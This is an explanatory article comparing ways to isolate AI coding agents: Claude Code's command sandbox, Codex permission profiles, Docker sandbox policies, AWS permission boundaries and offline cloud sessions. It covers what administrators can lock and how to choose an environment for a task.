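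The built-in command sandbox is the only kind of isolation Claude Code can enforce by itself. Administrators can require the sandbox, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and forbid retries outside it. But developers can still add folders where commands may write, or list commands to run outside the sandbox, because administrators can't lock most of those settings. Developers can normally also type unsandboxed commands themselves, though they could do that in any terminal.

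Administrators can lock the list of approved websites and prevent developers from restoring read access to folders the company has blocked. For files Claude should never touch, the University of Vermont recommends a centrally managed "deny" rule because users can't override it. Anthropic's command sandbox also applies these rules, so shell commands run inside it can't open those files either.

Containers are harder to make compulsory. A team can put a ready-made container configuration in each project, but Anthropic describes this as a convention because Claude Code also runs without it. To enforce the use of containers or virtual machines, a company has to control which software its employees can install. Locking down Claude Code, however thoroughly, doesn't stop them from installing a different agent.

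OpenAI's requirements for its own staff allow Codex's read-only and workspace modes but not full access. Companies can set similar limits with Codex's newer permission profiles. Once an administrator lists the allowed profiles, OpenAI blocks all others, including any that future versions add.

Docker sells a comparable service. According to Docker's *Organization policies*, developers can tighten the company's network rules but not loosen them. Developers could avoid the rules by signing in with a personal account, but Docker's *Organization governance* describes an option to block such accounts on company machines. These policies cover only sandboxes that run on employees' computers, so a company has to manage separate rules for Docker's cloud sandboxes.

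On Amazon's cloud, administrators can attach a permission boundary to each agent's role. According to AWS, the role can't exceed this boundary, even if someone later gives it a broader policy. A developer could still give the agent access to every test-data bucket, but not to payroll if the boundary excludes it. The boundary is stronger than a rule on a laptop because the cloud service checks it on every request, no matter which agent or script sent the request.

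Many teams will still rely partly on conventions. A guide from the University of Cambridge describes using Docker Sandboxes with a network policy that starts closed and is opened for each project as needed. The university calls this its "current experimental answer". A convention like this is useful while a team is learning what access its projects need, and mistakes are likely to be more common than deliberate evasion. It's a poor way to protect a production key, which is safer if the company keeps it off developers' laptops.

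### Choosing an environment for the job

The operating-system sandbox suits an experienced developer who can check its settings and knows where the laptop's secrets are. In this example, the developer changed several settings and still left both keys readable. Someone who has never heard of `~/.aws` would be safer in the cloud session, where the main defaults are strict and the personal files aren't present.

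The task can rule out some environments. If the tests start a database in Docker, they won't work in Claude Code's command sandbox, but they should usually work in Docker's virtual machine. If they need a phone connected to the laptop, they won't run in the cloud session. A company that wants to update packages in 300 projects every night would probably prefer a managed platform, since the updates shouldn't depend on somebody's laptop staying open.

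The data matters as much as the task. If a public project uses invented test data, a leak from the environment may do almost no harm, and the main concern is that someone merges a harmful change. With a hospital's software, even the test data may contain patient records, so the company may have to keep the work on its own machines and choose a model provider that is allowed to receive those records.

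The offline cloud session is the best fit for this update because the code is already on GitHub and the developer knows in advance which package to download. If the tests need another package, the developer has to change the setup script and run the task again, which takes a few minutes. If company rules forbid uploading the code to OpenAI's cloud, the local virtual machine is the next choice, and the developer should move `.env` out of the project folder before starting it.
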